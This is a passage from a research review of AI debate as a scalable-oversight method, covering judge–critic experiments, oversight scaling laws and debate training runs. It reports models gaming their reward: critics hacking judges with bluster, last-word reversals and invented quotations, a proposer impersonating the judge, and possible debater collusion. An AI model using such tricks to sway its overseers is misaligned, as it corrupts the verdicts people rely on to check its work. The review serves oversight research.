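Repeating a commercial experiment with open-weight debaters usually means using weaker models, which may change the result. Debate might fail to help when the debater and judge are small models but help when they are larger. It might also help with small models but stop working once the debaters are skilled enough to mislead the judge. Researchers without access to the strongest models need some idea of how far results from weaker models carry over to stronger ones.

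Elasky and colleagues ran the same protocol with five pairs of models in May 2026, so weaker and stronger pairs can be compared directly. The small group had funding from Coefficient Giving and API credits from Thinking Machines.

### Five pairs of models

In every pair, a stronger model played both the proposer and the critic, and a weaker model from the same company was the judge. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, so neither had to defend something it considered false. Both gave two rounds of speeches before the verdict. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The judge could see the whole problem in both conditions, so the critic couldn't help just by quoting text hidden from the judge.

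The score they used, macro-F1, stops a judge from doing well by accepting everything. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts all 100 is right 70% of the time but has caught no mistakes. Macro-F1 gives the judge one score on the correct solutions and another on the incorrect ones, and averages the two. Each score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the incorrect solutions, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that were justified, and recall is the share of incorrect solutions that the judge rejected. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.82 on the correct solutions and 0 on the incorrect ones, for an average of 0.41. A judge who accepts 60 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 incorrect ones scores 0.86 and 0.67, for an average of 0.76. In the table below, one point is 0.01 on this scale.

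| Debater | Judge | Task | Solved alone, debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 14.0 points | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | 14.0 points | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | 15.7 points | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | 1.4 points | −0.9 to 3.7 |
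| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points | −3.4 to 3.1 |

Three pairs gained a lot and two gained nothing measurable. For the larger Qwen pair, Elasky and colleagues put more trust in a lower figure of 7.3 points, which they got with a simpler prompt for the judge. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, which made the judge worse at consultancy.

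Most of the gains came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions more often. With Gemini, for example, the judge accepted a wrong solution in 18% of consultancies and 8% of debates. The critic's first statement produced the improvement, and later speeches made no measurable difference. The smallest useful debate therefore consists of one solution, one critique and one verdict.

The experiment was also cheap to run. Excluding the proposers' solutions, the debates cost about $184 for the Opus pair, $58 for the larger Qwen pair and $3 for the gpt-oss pair. All the conditions in the group's accounts cost roughly $830 in total, not counting the original solutions, failed runs and early trials.

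### What the judge does with a critic

Elasky and colleagues propose a condition that requires the critic to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

One programming problem shows the condition being met. The larger Qwen model had to write a program that builds a tree (a branching structure) whose branch sizes add up to a given total. For a tree with n points, the total must be at least 2n − 1, but the program only rejected totals below n. Without a critic, the judge traced the program on the sample inputs, found that it worked and accepted it. After the critic pointed out the lower limit, the judge made up a three-point example that neither debater had mentioned, saw the program fail on it and rejected the program.

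The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection very differently. A program gave the wrong answer when its input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge then wrote a table of checks listing a special rule for zero that the program did not contain, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate. For the smaller Qwen judge, the share fell from 67% to 53%. In the three pairs that gained, the judge had done its own checking in at least 91% of correct verdicts after debate. Claude Opus labelled the transcripts and no person checked its labels, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

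The models' ability to solve the problems would have been a poor predictor of which pairs gained. Of the three coding pairs, the smaller Qwen pair had the widest gap in this ability between debater and judge, at 13 percentage points, but it gained nothing. It lacked a critic that was much better than the judge at marking solutions. The critic's advantage was only 0.7 points, and in the gpt-oss pair the critic was slightly worse than the judge.

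The second part of the condition has weaker support than the first. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in a later post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge*, that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that judges were largely "rubber stamping" the critic, although the prompt told them to check for themselves. In the pairs that gained, the judge's score also ended up within 3 points of the critic's. A judge that simply copied a more accurate critic would produce the same pattern. Copying would still make the verdicts more accurate, but only if the critic was honest, which scalable oversight can't assume.

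The five pairs don't show which part of the condition matters, because in each pair the two parts either both held or both failed. Elasky and colleagues also warn that they can't separate the critic's advantage from general capability. They tested the two commercial pairs only on logic and the three open-weight pairs only on code, and the logic puzzles were much harder. They describe the condition as a hypothesis that fits five cases.

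### How a weak pair can produce a false null

A university group with only the gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairs could have run a careful experiment, testing nearly a thousand problems with each pair, and would have found no gain and reported a null result. Elasky and colleagues calculate that they would probably have detected a gain of 3 to 5 points in those pairs, so a large effect in them is unlikely. But the group would have been wrong to conclude that debate doesn't help weak judges in general.

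The group could have found the effect without a closed model. The larger Qwen pair has open weights, and its debater takes about 244 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, which would fit on four H100s. Qwen3.5-35B benefited from a stronger critic's objections when it was the judge, but its own objections didn't help a smaller judge.

Two members of the group, Elasky and Nakasako, had already reported a mostly null result with weaker models in February 2026. They paired GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B, on programming tasks and an easier set of visual puzzles. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, about the same in four and better in one. In nearly every condition, showing the judge only the proposed solutions, without speeches, worked at least as well as either method.

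Weak models may not be the whole explanation. In half the conditions, two proposers each offered a solution, and the judge tended to assume that one of them must be right. On the programming tasks, the GPT-5-nano judge accepted 90% of wrong solutions after such debates, compared with 39% after consultancy. In their May paper, Elasky and colleagues attribute that result to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the programming collection. They found at least one such problem in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. If a test was wrong, a critic could truthfully say that a program would fail it. Elasky and colleagues also changed the format and the tasks between the two studies, so the later success can't be credited to stronger models alone.

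The February experiment includes a check that groups with limited models can use. When the researchers had the GPT-5 debaters write four versions of each speech and kept the best, accuracy on the visual puzzles rose from 72.6% to 80.1% in debates with a single proposer. In the matching consultancy, it fell from 78.0% to 75.0%, so somewhat better speeches were enough to reverse the ranking. If selection raises debate's accuracy in this way, a null result from single drafts probably reflects the debaters more than the method. The check isn't decisive, because selection slightly favoured consultancy in the two matching comparisons on the programming tasks.

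A capable judge can also hide the effect. Elasky and colleagues had the larger Qwen pair's transcripts judged again, replacing the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had written the speeches.

| Judge | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |

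The stronger judge could find most of the mistakes alone, which left little for the critic to add. With the simpler prompt, the gain fell to 1.9 points, which could be chance. So a stronger model can make debate look better or worse, depending on whether it is the critic or the judge.

Before running an experiment, researchers can check whether a critic and judge are worth pairing by having each mark the same solutions separately. The larger Qwen pair's judge marked 988 solutions alone for about $16. If the critic isn't clearly more accurate than the judge, a null result mostly confirms that the critic couldn't help, and researchers should try another critic, a weaker judge or a different task before concluding that the protocol doesn't work.

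### The later results in mathematics

In June, Elasky and colleagues added results on more than 700 hard mathematics problems for each of the three open-weight pairs. The table gives macro-F1. In the shorter versions, the judge saw only the solution, or the solution and the critic's first statement.

| Pair | Solution alone | Full consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
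| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In mathematics, the gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing on code, did 6 points better with debate than with consultancy. But its judge did just as well when it saw only the solution, so the difference came from consultancy making the judge worse. Only the larger Qwen pair did better with debate than with either consultancy or the solution alone.

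A group that compared debate only with consultancy would have concluded that debate with gpt-oss succeeded in mathematics and failed in code. By that comparison, Elasky and colleagues report gains in five of the eight combinations of pair and subject. The result for one pair didn't carry over from code to mathematics, so it is risky to assume that debate starts to work above some level of general model strength.

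In the comments on the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments questioned the use of macro-F1. The score is higher for judges who accept and reject in more equal numbers, even when they are guessing. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who flips a coin scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges accept more, so it could score below debate for this reason alone. Elasky and colleagues replied that the bias would account for about 1 point of debate's 14-point lead for the larger Qwen pair on code. They also gave plain accuracy, on which debate led by 7.6 percentage points for that pair and about 11 for each commercial pair. In mathematics, its lead for the larger Qwen pair was only 2.5 points. Debate led on both measures, but macro-F1 makes some of its gains look bigger.

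The same commenter argued that letting the critic agree makes the format closer to grading with added steps than to debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format isn't adversarial. They had chosen it to make the comparison with consultancy fair, since nobody had to argue for a known mistake. As a result, the study provides less evidence about the original proposal, in which one debater benefits from deceiving the judge.

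### A rating for judges and a rating for debaters

Five pairs are too few to draw a curve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used up to 14 models to study how the chance of successful oversight changes with the abilities of the overseer and the model being overseen. The four researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, prompted existing models without training any.

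They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. Every model plays both roles against every other model and gets a separate Elo rating for each role. The overseer's chance of winning follows the formula that Khan and colleagues used to compare debaters. If a judge is rated 1,000 and the debaters 1,400, the judge should be right in 1/(1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11 of the debates, or about 9%.

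Those ratings apply only within the game. Engels and colleagues measure general ability separately, with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They then fit a curve from general ability to skill in the game. The curve is flat for models too weak to play properly. Between two levels of general ability, g₁ and g₂, it rises in a straight line:

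skill in the game = lowest skill + α × (g − g₁)

Here g is the model's general ability, and α is how many points of skill the model gains for each point of general ability. Above g₂ the curve is flat again, because a model that already plays perfectly can't improve.

One test of this three-stage shape used a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always brings the count to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the three stages. Weak models did badly, ratings rose steadily among stronger ones, and the best models had all found the winning strategy.

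Engels and colleagues tested debate on 20 questions from each of four collections. On questions about common misconceptions, models with higher general ability were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at defeating a judge. Two of the other collections showed a similar pattern, and on the fourth, ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues attribute the debaters' lack of improvement to the adversarial format, presumably because a stronger model also argues better for the truth. If both trends continued, oversight by debate would get easier as judges improved.

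The main estimate by Engels and colleagues is the chance that a chain of overseers succeeds. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, until the chain reaches the strongest model. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each give 64% overall. When the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimate a 51.7% chance of success with debate, using the best number of steps. For their other three games, which involve a hidden traitor, sabotaged code and a simulated escape, the estimates are between 9% and 14%.

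At this gap in model strength, the fitted lines from Engels and colleagues predict that the judge learns almost nothing from the debate. A judge who picks a side at random is right in half of all debates, as the paper points out, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimated success rate for debate is 1.7 points above that 50% baseline. These results don't support the summary on their institute's website, which concludes that debate looks workable and the other games do not.

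### Extending the line beyond the tested models

No judge in the study faced debaters 400 points above it, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 for a small Llama model to 1,377 for a version of GPT-4o. The 51.7% figure therefore comes from extending the fitted lines, and it is right only if several conditions that held among the tested models also hold beyond that range.

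Extrapolating beyond the tested range requires the judge's skill to keep rising at the same rate. Engels and colleagues assume that it does and leave out the upper plateau that their own curve predicts once a game is solved. Even within the tested range, the slope is uncertain. With only 20 questions, the margin of error for one judge and one set of debaters is about 22 percentage points either way. Combining many pairs of models reduces the noise from individual answers, but not the risk that those 20 questions were unusual.

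The rise also has to come from debate rather than from what the judge already knows. A stronger judge is more likely to know that a common misconception is false, and will then get the question right whatever the debaters say. The ratings don't separate this knowledge from the benefit of hearing the arguments. In the experiment with the replacement Qwen judge, the score after debate stayed almost level while debate's contribution shrank by three quarters, so a curve based only on how often the judge is right would not have shown the change.

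A measure of general ability has to relate to oversight in the same way for every overseer. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like, and Engels and colleagues call them reasonable but imperfect. An experiment by Carro and colleagues suggests that a single scale may not be enough. People started out less accurate than the small open-weight models that served as judges, but they gained from debate and the models did not.

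For results to carry over to stronger models, judges also have to keep making the same kinds of mistake. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a forum post, describes debates in which the judge could have statements checked. In about 80% of the cases where checking made an 8-billion-parameter judge worse, the judge trusted the dishonest debater because it had said something true but irrelevant. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, a different error caused about 60% of such cases. A remedy developed on the small judge might do little for the large one.

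The assumption about debaters is probably the weakest. Their line is flat only if a stronger model gains as much from arguing for the truth as from arguing against it. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* raises the concern that, on questions that are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. Two debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge, a possibility that Engels and colleagues set aside. They prompted their models to deceive, and note that fine-tuning would have been more realistic, but they couldn't fine-tune the whole range of models because many were proprietary.

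An outside researcher can test part of the extrapolation with an API account. Engels and colleagues collected their data between February and April 2025, and companies have since released much stronger models. A group could keep the published curve fixed, use it to predict the results for these newer models and then run the debates. The experiment should include a condition in which the judge answers alone, and it should use far more than 20 questions. If the predictions failed, there would be little reason to trust the curve for models that don't exist yet. If they held, that would be evidence that the curve extends to the newer models, but only for debaters that nobody had trained to win.

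## Training debaters outside and inside a frontier laboratory

Debate was first proposed as a training method, and no debate is needed once the model is in use. Kenton and colleagues trained a model this way at Google DeepMind in 2026, intending to keep only the opening answer after training. The critic's attack on that answer served to make the reward more accurate.

The important outcome is whether the model's own answers improve. Experiments that only prompt models usually measure how often the judge is right, and that can change once training starts. Suppose a judge with a critic's help gives the right verdict on 80% of solutions. If the judge's mistakes on the other 20% share a cause, such as trusting a confident closing line, solutions with that line earn more reward and the model writes more of them. After enough training steps, most solutions may contain that line, and the 80% figure,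 measured on earlier solutions, would no longer apply.

Researchers also can't learn from prompting how long an improvement lasts as training continues. A researcher with an answer key can track accuracy and stop training when it peaks. The tasks that scalable oversight is meant for have no answer key, so the developer sees only the judge's approval, which may keep rising after accuracy has started to fall.

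### A first success at New York University

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first case in which training models to debate made a judge more accurate. In 2023, a researcher at Anthropic had trained Claude for one-round debates without a significant gain. Arnesen's group at NYU wrote in *NYU Debate Training Update* that it aimed to support oversight research outside the major laboratories with open models and code. Others have built on its work to some extent, since Elasky and colleagues ran their 2026 debates on an extended version of Arnesen's software.

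The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model that needs about 16 gigabytes of memory to run. They again debated questions about stories the judge could not see. One had to defend the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The model first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches from earlier experiments, most by GPT-4-Turbo and the rest by the university's human debaters.

It then debated itself. At each of one side's turns, the program drew two speeches for that side, played out both versions of the debate and recorded how confident the judge was in that side at the end. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. In its standard form it uses only which text won, but Arnesen and colleagues also used the margin. They trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability

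1 / (1 + e^(−7(C₁ − C₂)))

where C₁ and C₂ are the judge's confidence after each speech. If the two speeches leave the judge 80% and 60% confident, the target is about 80%. Each debate produced three pairs of speeches, so 1,252 questions argued from both sides gave 7,512 pairs. The group collected that many twice.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the group fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on about 1,600 verdicts by human judges. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half of the time. The university's computing centre supplied hardware and OpenAI supplied credits. To save memory, the group trained only a small set of added parameters.

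During training, the debater's win rate against its other versions rose from 31% to 67%. The judge never learned from these debaters' speeches, yet its accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points, an increase that is hard to attribute to chance. Consultants also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy with them showed no trend.

Arnesen and colleagues added two fairer versions of consultancy to find out where debate's advantage came from. The accuracies below are averages over all stages of training.

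| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, each written without sight of the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides, with replies | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for most of the difference. Replies can account for at most 2 points of it, and one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, worked just as well as two-round ones. The fully trained debater also quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start of training. Longer quotations give more information to a judge who can't see the story, so this may be another case of debaters supplying evidence.

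Having an opponent during training also seems to have mattered. In a one-round test, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge and differ only in how the speakers were trained. From halfway through training, the judge reached more accurate verdicts with the debate-trained models. The group also showed both kinds of speech to a second judge, GPT-4o. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had probably learned tricks that worked on the original judge in particular.

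This work required only a small model and ordinary university resources. But training on two batches of preference pairs put limited pressure on the judge. The experimenters also assigned the answers, so the model could not learn to give better ones.

### A training run for $250

In 2026 the team mentioned at the start that limited its model's reasoning to 768 tokens, made up of two participants in the MATS research programme and their two mentors, let the model choose its answer. A proposer solved a mathematics problem, a critic attacked the solution and a judge decided whether to accept it. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the critic, and the critic then gave a final response.

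Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, and the same Qwen model judged a second set of runs. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a public collection of competition questions. The team did its training through Tinker, a service that runs reinforcement learning on open-weight models and charges by the token.

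For comparison, the team trained one proposer on the true answers, which it expected to set the ceiling, and another on the judge's verdicts without a critic, which it expected to set the floor. With the Llama judge, the proposer's accuracy rose in every condition, and both versions with a critic finished between the floor and the ceiling. With the Qwen judge, accuracy differed little between conditions, since that judge made almost no mistakes at the start and a critic had little to correct.

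Meanwhile, the judge became less accurate. In the longer version with Llama, its agreement with the true answers fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate in harsh language, even correct ones. It also learned to say in its first speech that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same attacks also misled the stronger judge, but more slowly.

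A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects most correct solutions. The training compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution earns 0.15 more on average than a wrong one, so training still favors correct solutions.

This has a limit, because the proposer learns nothing from a group of solutions that all get the same reward. If the judge accepts only 5% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, it will reject all eight solutions in a group with four of each about 78% of the time. The proposer might still have been improving at the end of the MATS runs because the critic had not yet fully undermined the judge's accuracy.

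The team ran each condition with one random seed and had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the proposer alone. It had also not yet compared a trained critic with an untrained one, so the gain over the floor might come from having a critic rather than from training it. The team presents the runs as early signs that the approach can work and makes no claim about which method is best.

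Its cost estimate is more useful to other groups than the exact accuracies. A debate in the longer version has four speeches and two pieces of private reasoning, one before the solution and one before the first critique. If each piece reaches the 768-token limit, the model generates about 4,600 tokens per debate. It also reads about 10,000 tokens of prompts and earlier speeches, and the service runs about 8,000 tokens through the training calculation. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems.

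| Work in one training step | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Writing | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Training | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

These add up to $2.64, which the team rounds to about $2.50. A run of 100 steps then costs about $250, and four conditions with three runs each cost about $3,000. That is less than New York University's researchers would have paid writers for the arguments in their first debate experiment in 2022. The estimate leaves out the judge and the failed attempts before a run works. The team's first estimate was roughly ten times too low because it left out the eight debates per problem. A larger or newer model could easily raise the cost tenfold again. The team has since left the service to train more cheaply and quickly.

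### Selection in place of training

Before the MATS team had a working training system, it tried to study debaters through prompting alone. It showed debaters how earlier debates had gone, and the debaters began to reason about how to persuade the judge, but the team thought this looked unlike what reinforcement learning would produce. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that shares a mentor with the MATS team, used selection to imitate training. Its method was a more systematic version of picking the best of several drafts, as in the prompting experiments.

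For each question, a program collects 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique. A judge scores every path through this tree. To imitate a critic trained to win, the program favours the critiques that lower the judge's score most. To imitate a trained proposer, it favours the solutions that keep a high score even against those critiques. If an item ranks r-th from the bottom out of N, then the chance of picking it as the best of n random draws is

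(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The top solution out of 50 has an 18% chance of being drawn at least once in ten draws, compared with 2% in a single draw. After collecting the tree, the researchers can set n, the number of draws, separately for the proposer and the critic to find out which side's improvement affects the results.

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and an open-weight Qwen model as the judge, on 28 questions from programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. With no critic, stronger selection on the programming questions raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy, but selecting the critic's best attacks gave no measurable improvement over its ordinary ones. Letting the proposer reply helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with proofs, where giving the proposer more thinking tokens worked better than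 a debate.

If this held for real training, developers could leave the critic untrained and avoid most of the trouble the MATS team had. Kenton and colleagues report the opposite from preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, in which an untrained critic did no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible. Selection works on one question at a time, so it can't produce a trick that a model reuses across questions. A proposer in real training could learn such a trick against a critic that never changes. The results could also differ because Arcadia Alignment used so few questions that only a large improvement in the critic would have shown up.

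Selection is also expensive. The full tree takes about 52,500 calls for one question, which Arcadia Alignment prices at about $500 for the debaters and $3 for the judge. One question costs as much as two of the MATS team's training runs, and 28 full trees would cost about $14,000. Much of that is the price of using a commercial model. To save money, the group also switched off the debaters' hidden reasoning. As a result, the critic would often claim a flaw, withdraw the claim and move on to the next, and by the time it found a real mistake the judge no longer accepted its claims.

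### The experiment at Google DeepMind

In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues published the training experiment that produced the impersonating model described at the beginning. They started from a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model started slightly below that score and soon passed it, so its advantage over the judge developed during training.

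A single model learned to play both proposer and critic. For each problem, the training program chose at random which role to train, kept the debate so far fixed, and generated several versions of the next speech. The judge gave eight verdicts on each debate. If six of them accepted the solution, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Averaging eight verdicts makes the reward less noisy and more informative than a single yes or no.

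To follow the judge's quality, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong ones it rejects. FP counts the wrong solutions it accepts, and FN the correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge that guesses has one of about 0. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, its MCC is 0.52. If the proposer's tricks later lead it to accept 69 correct and 27 wrong solutions, its accuracy falls only from 80% to 72%, but its MCC falls to 0.20. MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can detect both kinds of judge hacking.

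Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. Besides impersonating the judge, the model learned to declare problems flawed and to write with great authority. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, which convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but the judge was mostly unconvinced by this.

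The 45% recovery mentioned earlier rests on the model's best accuracy with debate (74.74%), without a critic (72.63%) and when trained on the true answers (77.30%):

PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The published margins of error give rough 95% intervals of 0.7 to 3.5 points for the gain and 15% to 75% for the share of the gap recovered. These intervals are somewhat too narrow, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The ceiling comes from a single run, compared with four for debate and three for the proposer alone.

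The gain in peak accuracy is also less important than how well debate training preserves accuracy after the peak. The researchers found each run's peak by checking the true answers, which a developer on a real oversight task could not do. Without a critic, the developer would probably train past the peak and end up with a worse model, but with debate they could stop at almost any later point and lose little accuracy.

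The team tried two simpler remedies. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy. In another test, they told the proposer to give wrong answers. The reward overrode the instruction after about a fifth of training, and the proposer's best accuracy was close to normal. This is a mild test, since the proposer was only following a prompt and had no other incentive to give wrong answers.

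### Why the critics behaved differently

The two 2026 experiments seem to contradict each other. Adding a trained critic ruined the judge in one and protected it in the other.

| | MATS team | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Qwen3-30B-A3B, open-weight | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class, in-house |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Public, mostly within the model's reach | Private, with room to improve |
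| Longest critique | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Runs | One per condition | Three without a critic, four with one |
| Judge, with a critic | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Stayed reliable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the problems, noting that the MATS team's model had largely mastered MATH before training, both as proposer and as critic. The model's reasoning was restricted to 768 tokens, so it may have gained accuracy mostly by learning to work within that limit. This is a good reason to be cautious about the rise in the proposer's accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the critic turned to abuse.

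The DeepMind critic did much the same in preliminary runs without a word limit. Its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because longer critiques swayed the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy then collapsed. They had to cap the critiques, but the critic still used bold type and capital letters and asserted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. They now consider judge hacking the default result of debate training with current models and protocols, unless the developer restricts the players. The MATS team's limit of 768 tokens is nearly 600 words, about four times the longest critique Kenton and colleagues allowed, so it may simply have left the critic too much space.

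The judge's strength probably also matters. Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had fewer than 50 words for its verdict. On the same problems, and with the word limit in place, the critic now bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the proposer had misread the question. The judge often believed it. The MATS team found something similar with its small Llama judge, but an easy dataset cannot explain the result here.

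Giving the proposer a reply made the weaker judge nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with only a solution and a critique, even though the replies were poorly argued, with accusations against the critic and more capital letters. The reply did not improve the normal judge's accuracy. In the MATS team's longer version, the critic spoke after the proposer's reply, and the reversal in its last speech depended on that order. Ending with the proposer would have prevented this trick without extra resources, but it would give the last word to the side whose mistakes the judge is supposed to catch.

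Researchers disagree on how much the critic's dishonesty matters. Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because the developer discards its speeches. They compare it to a lawyer who argues the case regardless of the truth. They worry more about empty bluster, because a word limit that contains it may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. In a separate test, they rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. So a critic may be able to identify a wrong solution but not show the judge that it is wrong.

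Another concern with the DeepMind design is that one set of parameters plays both roles, so the model that gives the final answers also learned to invent quotations as a critic. It is not yet known whether this behavior spreads to the model's other work, and both teams leave effects on honesty to later research. Using separate models would avoid part of the problem but double the memory needed. Carro and colleagues, an outside group, consider the results promising for debate training but think the problem of preventing judge exploitation remains unsolved.

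### What another group could repeat

Nobody outside Google DeepMind can rerun its experiment exactly or check whether some feature of the private training algorithm kept the critic in balance. The researchers lowered the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep two-player training stable, and they say the whole method needed care and repeated adjustment.

Much of what made the experiment work is nevertheless public. Kenton and colleagues published their prompts, word limits, reward rule and how they alternate between training the proposer and the critic. Averaging eight verdicts takes money but no special access. The experiment may be harder to reproduce without adjusting every parameter. The New York group trained only a small set of added parameters, and no experiment has compared the two approaches on the same debate.

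The DeepMind design would cost considerably more than $250 a run, partly because of the judge. Its eight explanations of 3,000 words make about 32,000 tokens per debate, roughly seven times what the two MATS debaters could write in an entire debate. At the price the MATS team paid for generated text, the explanations for 512 debates would add almost $5 to every step. If each player also used 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the debaters would cost about $7 per step. Eight runs, the number in DeepMind's main comparison, would then cost about $10,000 with 100 steps each, or $50,000 with 500. The amount of reasoning and the number of steps are guesses, but these totals are within the range of a research grant and well beyond what most doctoral students can spend.

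A suitable set of problems may be harder to find than the money. The MATS team has asked other researchers for suggestions, because developers have already trained their models on many public collections of problems with clear answers. The set must be large, and its problems must be too hard for the model at the start but easy enough for it to learn from. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, everything happened faster, and what the model learned about mathematics carried over to new problems much less well than what it learned about persuading the judge. A model can reuse a phrase that fools the judge on any question, but it can use a method for counting triangles on only a few. The AIME has only 30 new problems a year, so a university that trained on nothing else would make judge hacking easier for its model.

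Mathematics is also convenient for both teams because its problems have answer keys. The tasks they care about, such as open-ended research, do not, and a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely plausible one. Kenton and colleagues suggest training smaller models on such tasks and using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, in place of the true answers. An outside group could do this with an open-weight model and an API account. The group would have to assume that the more powerful model is not misled by the same arguments, but it could have human experts check a sample of that model's verdicts.

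Some of the disagreement between the existing experiments would cost less to settle. A group could reuse the MATS set-up with the weak Llama judge and test four versions, combining a critique limit of 100 words or 768 tokens with a trained or untrained critic. Running each version three times would cost about $3,000 by the MATS team's estimate. If the word limit alone kept the judge reliable, then the outside experiment went wrong because it lacked a better rule on critique length. If the untrained critic did as well as the trained one, developers could skip training the critic, which is the most difficult part of debate training. MATH is too easy to show how much debate can improve accuracy, but the critic still learned to hack the judge on it.

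## Small models as stand-ins for weak supervisors and strong students

Training by debate is expensive partly because a judge has to read every new answer the model writes. In weak-to-strong generalisation, by contrast, a small model labels a fixed set of examples before the larger model starts training. The larger model then trains on those labels, and the experimenter measures how much better it performs than the small one.

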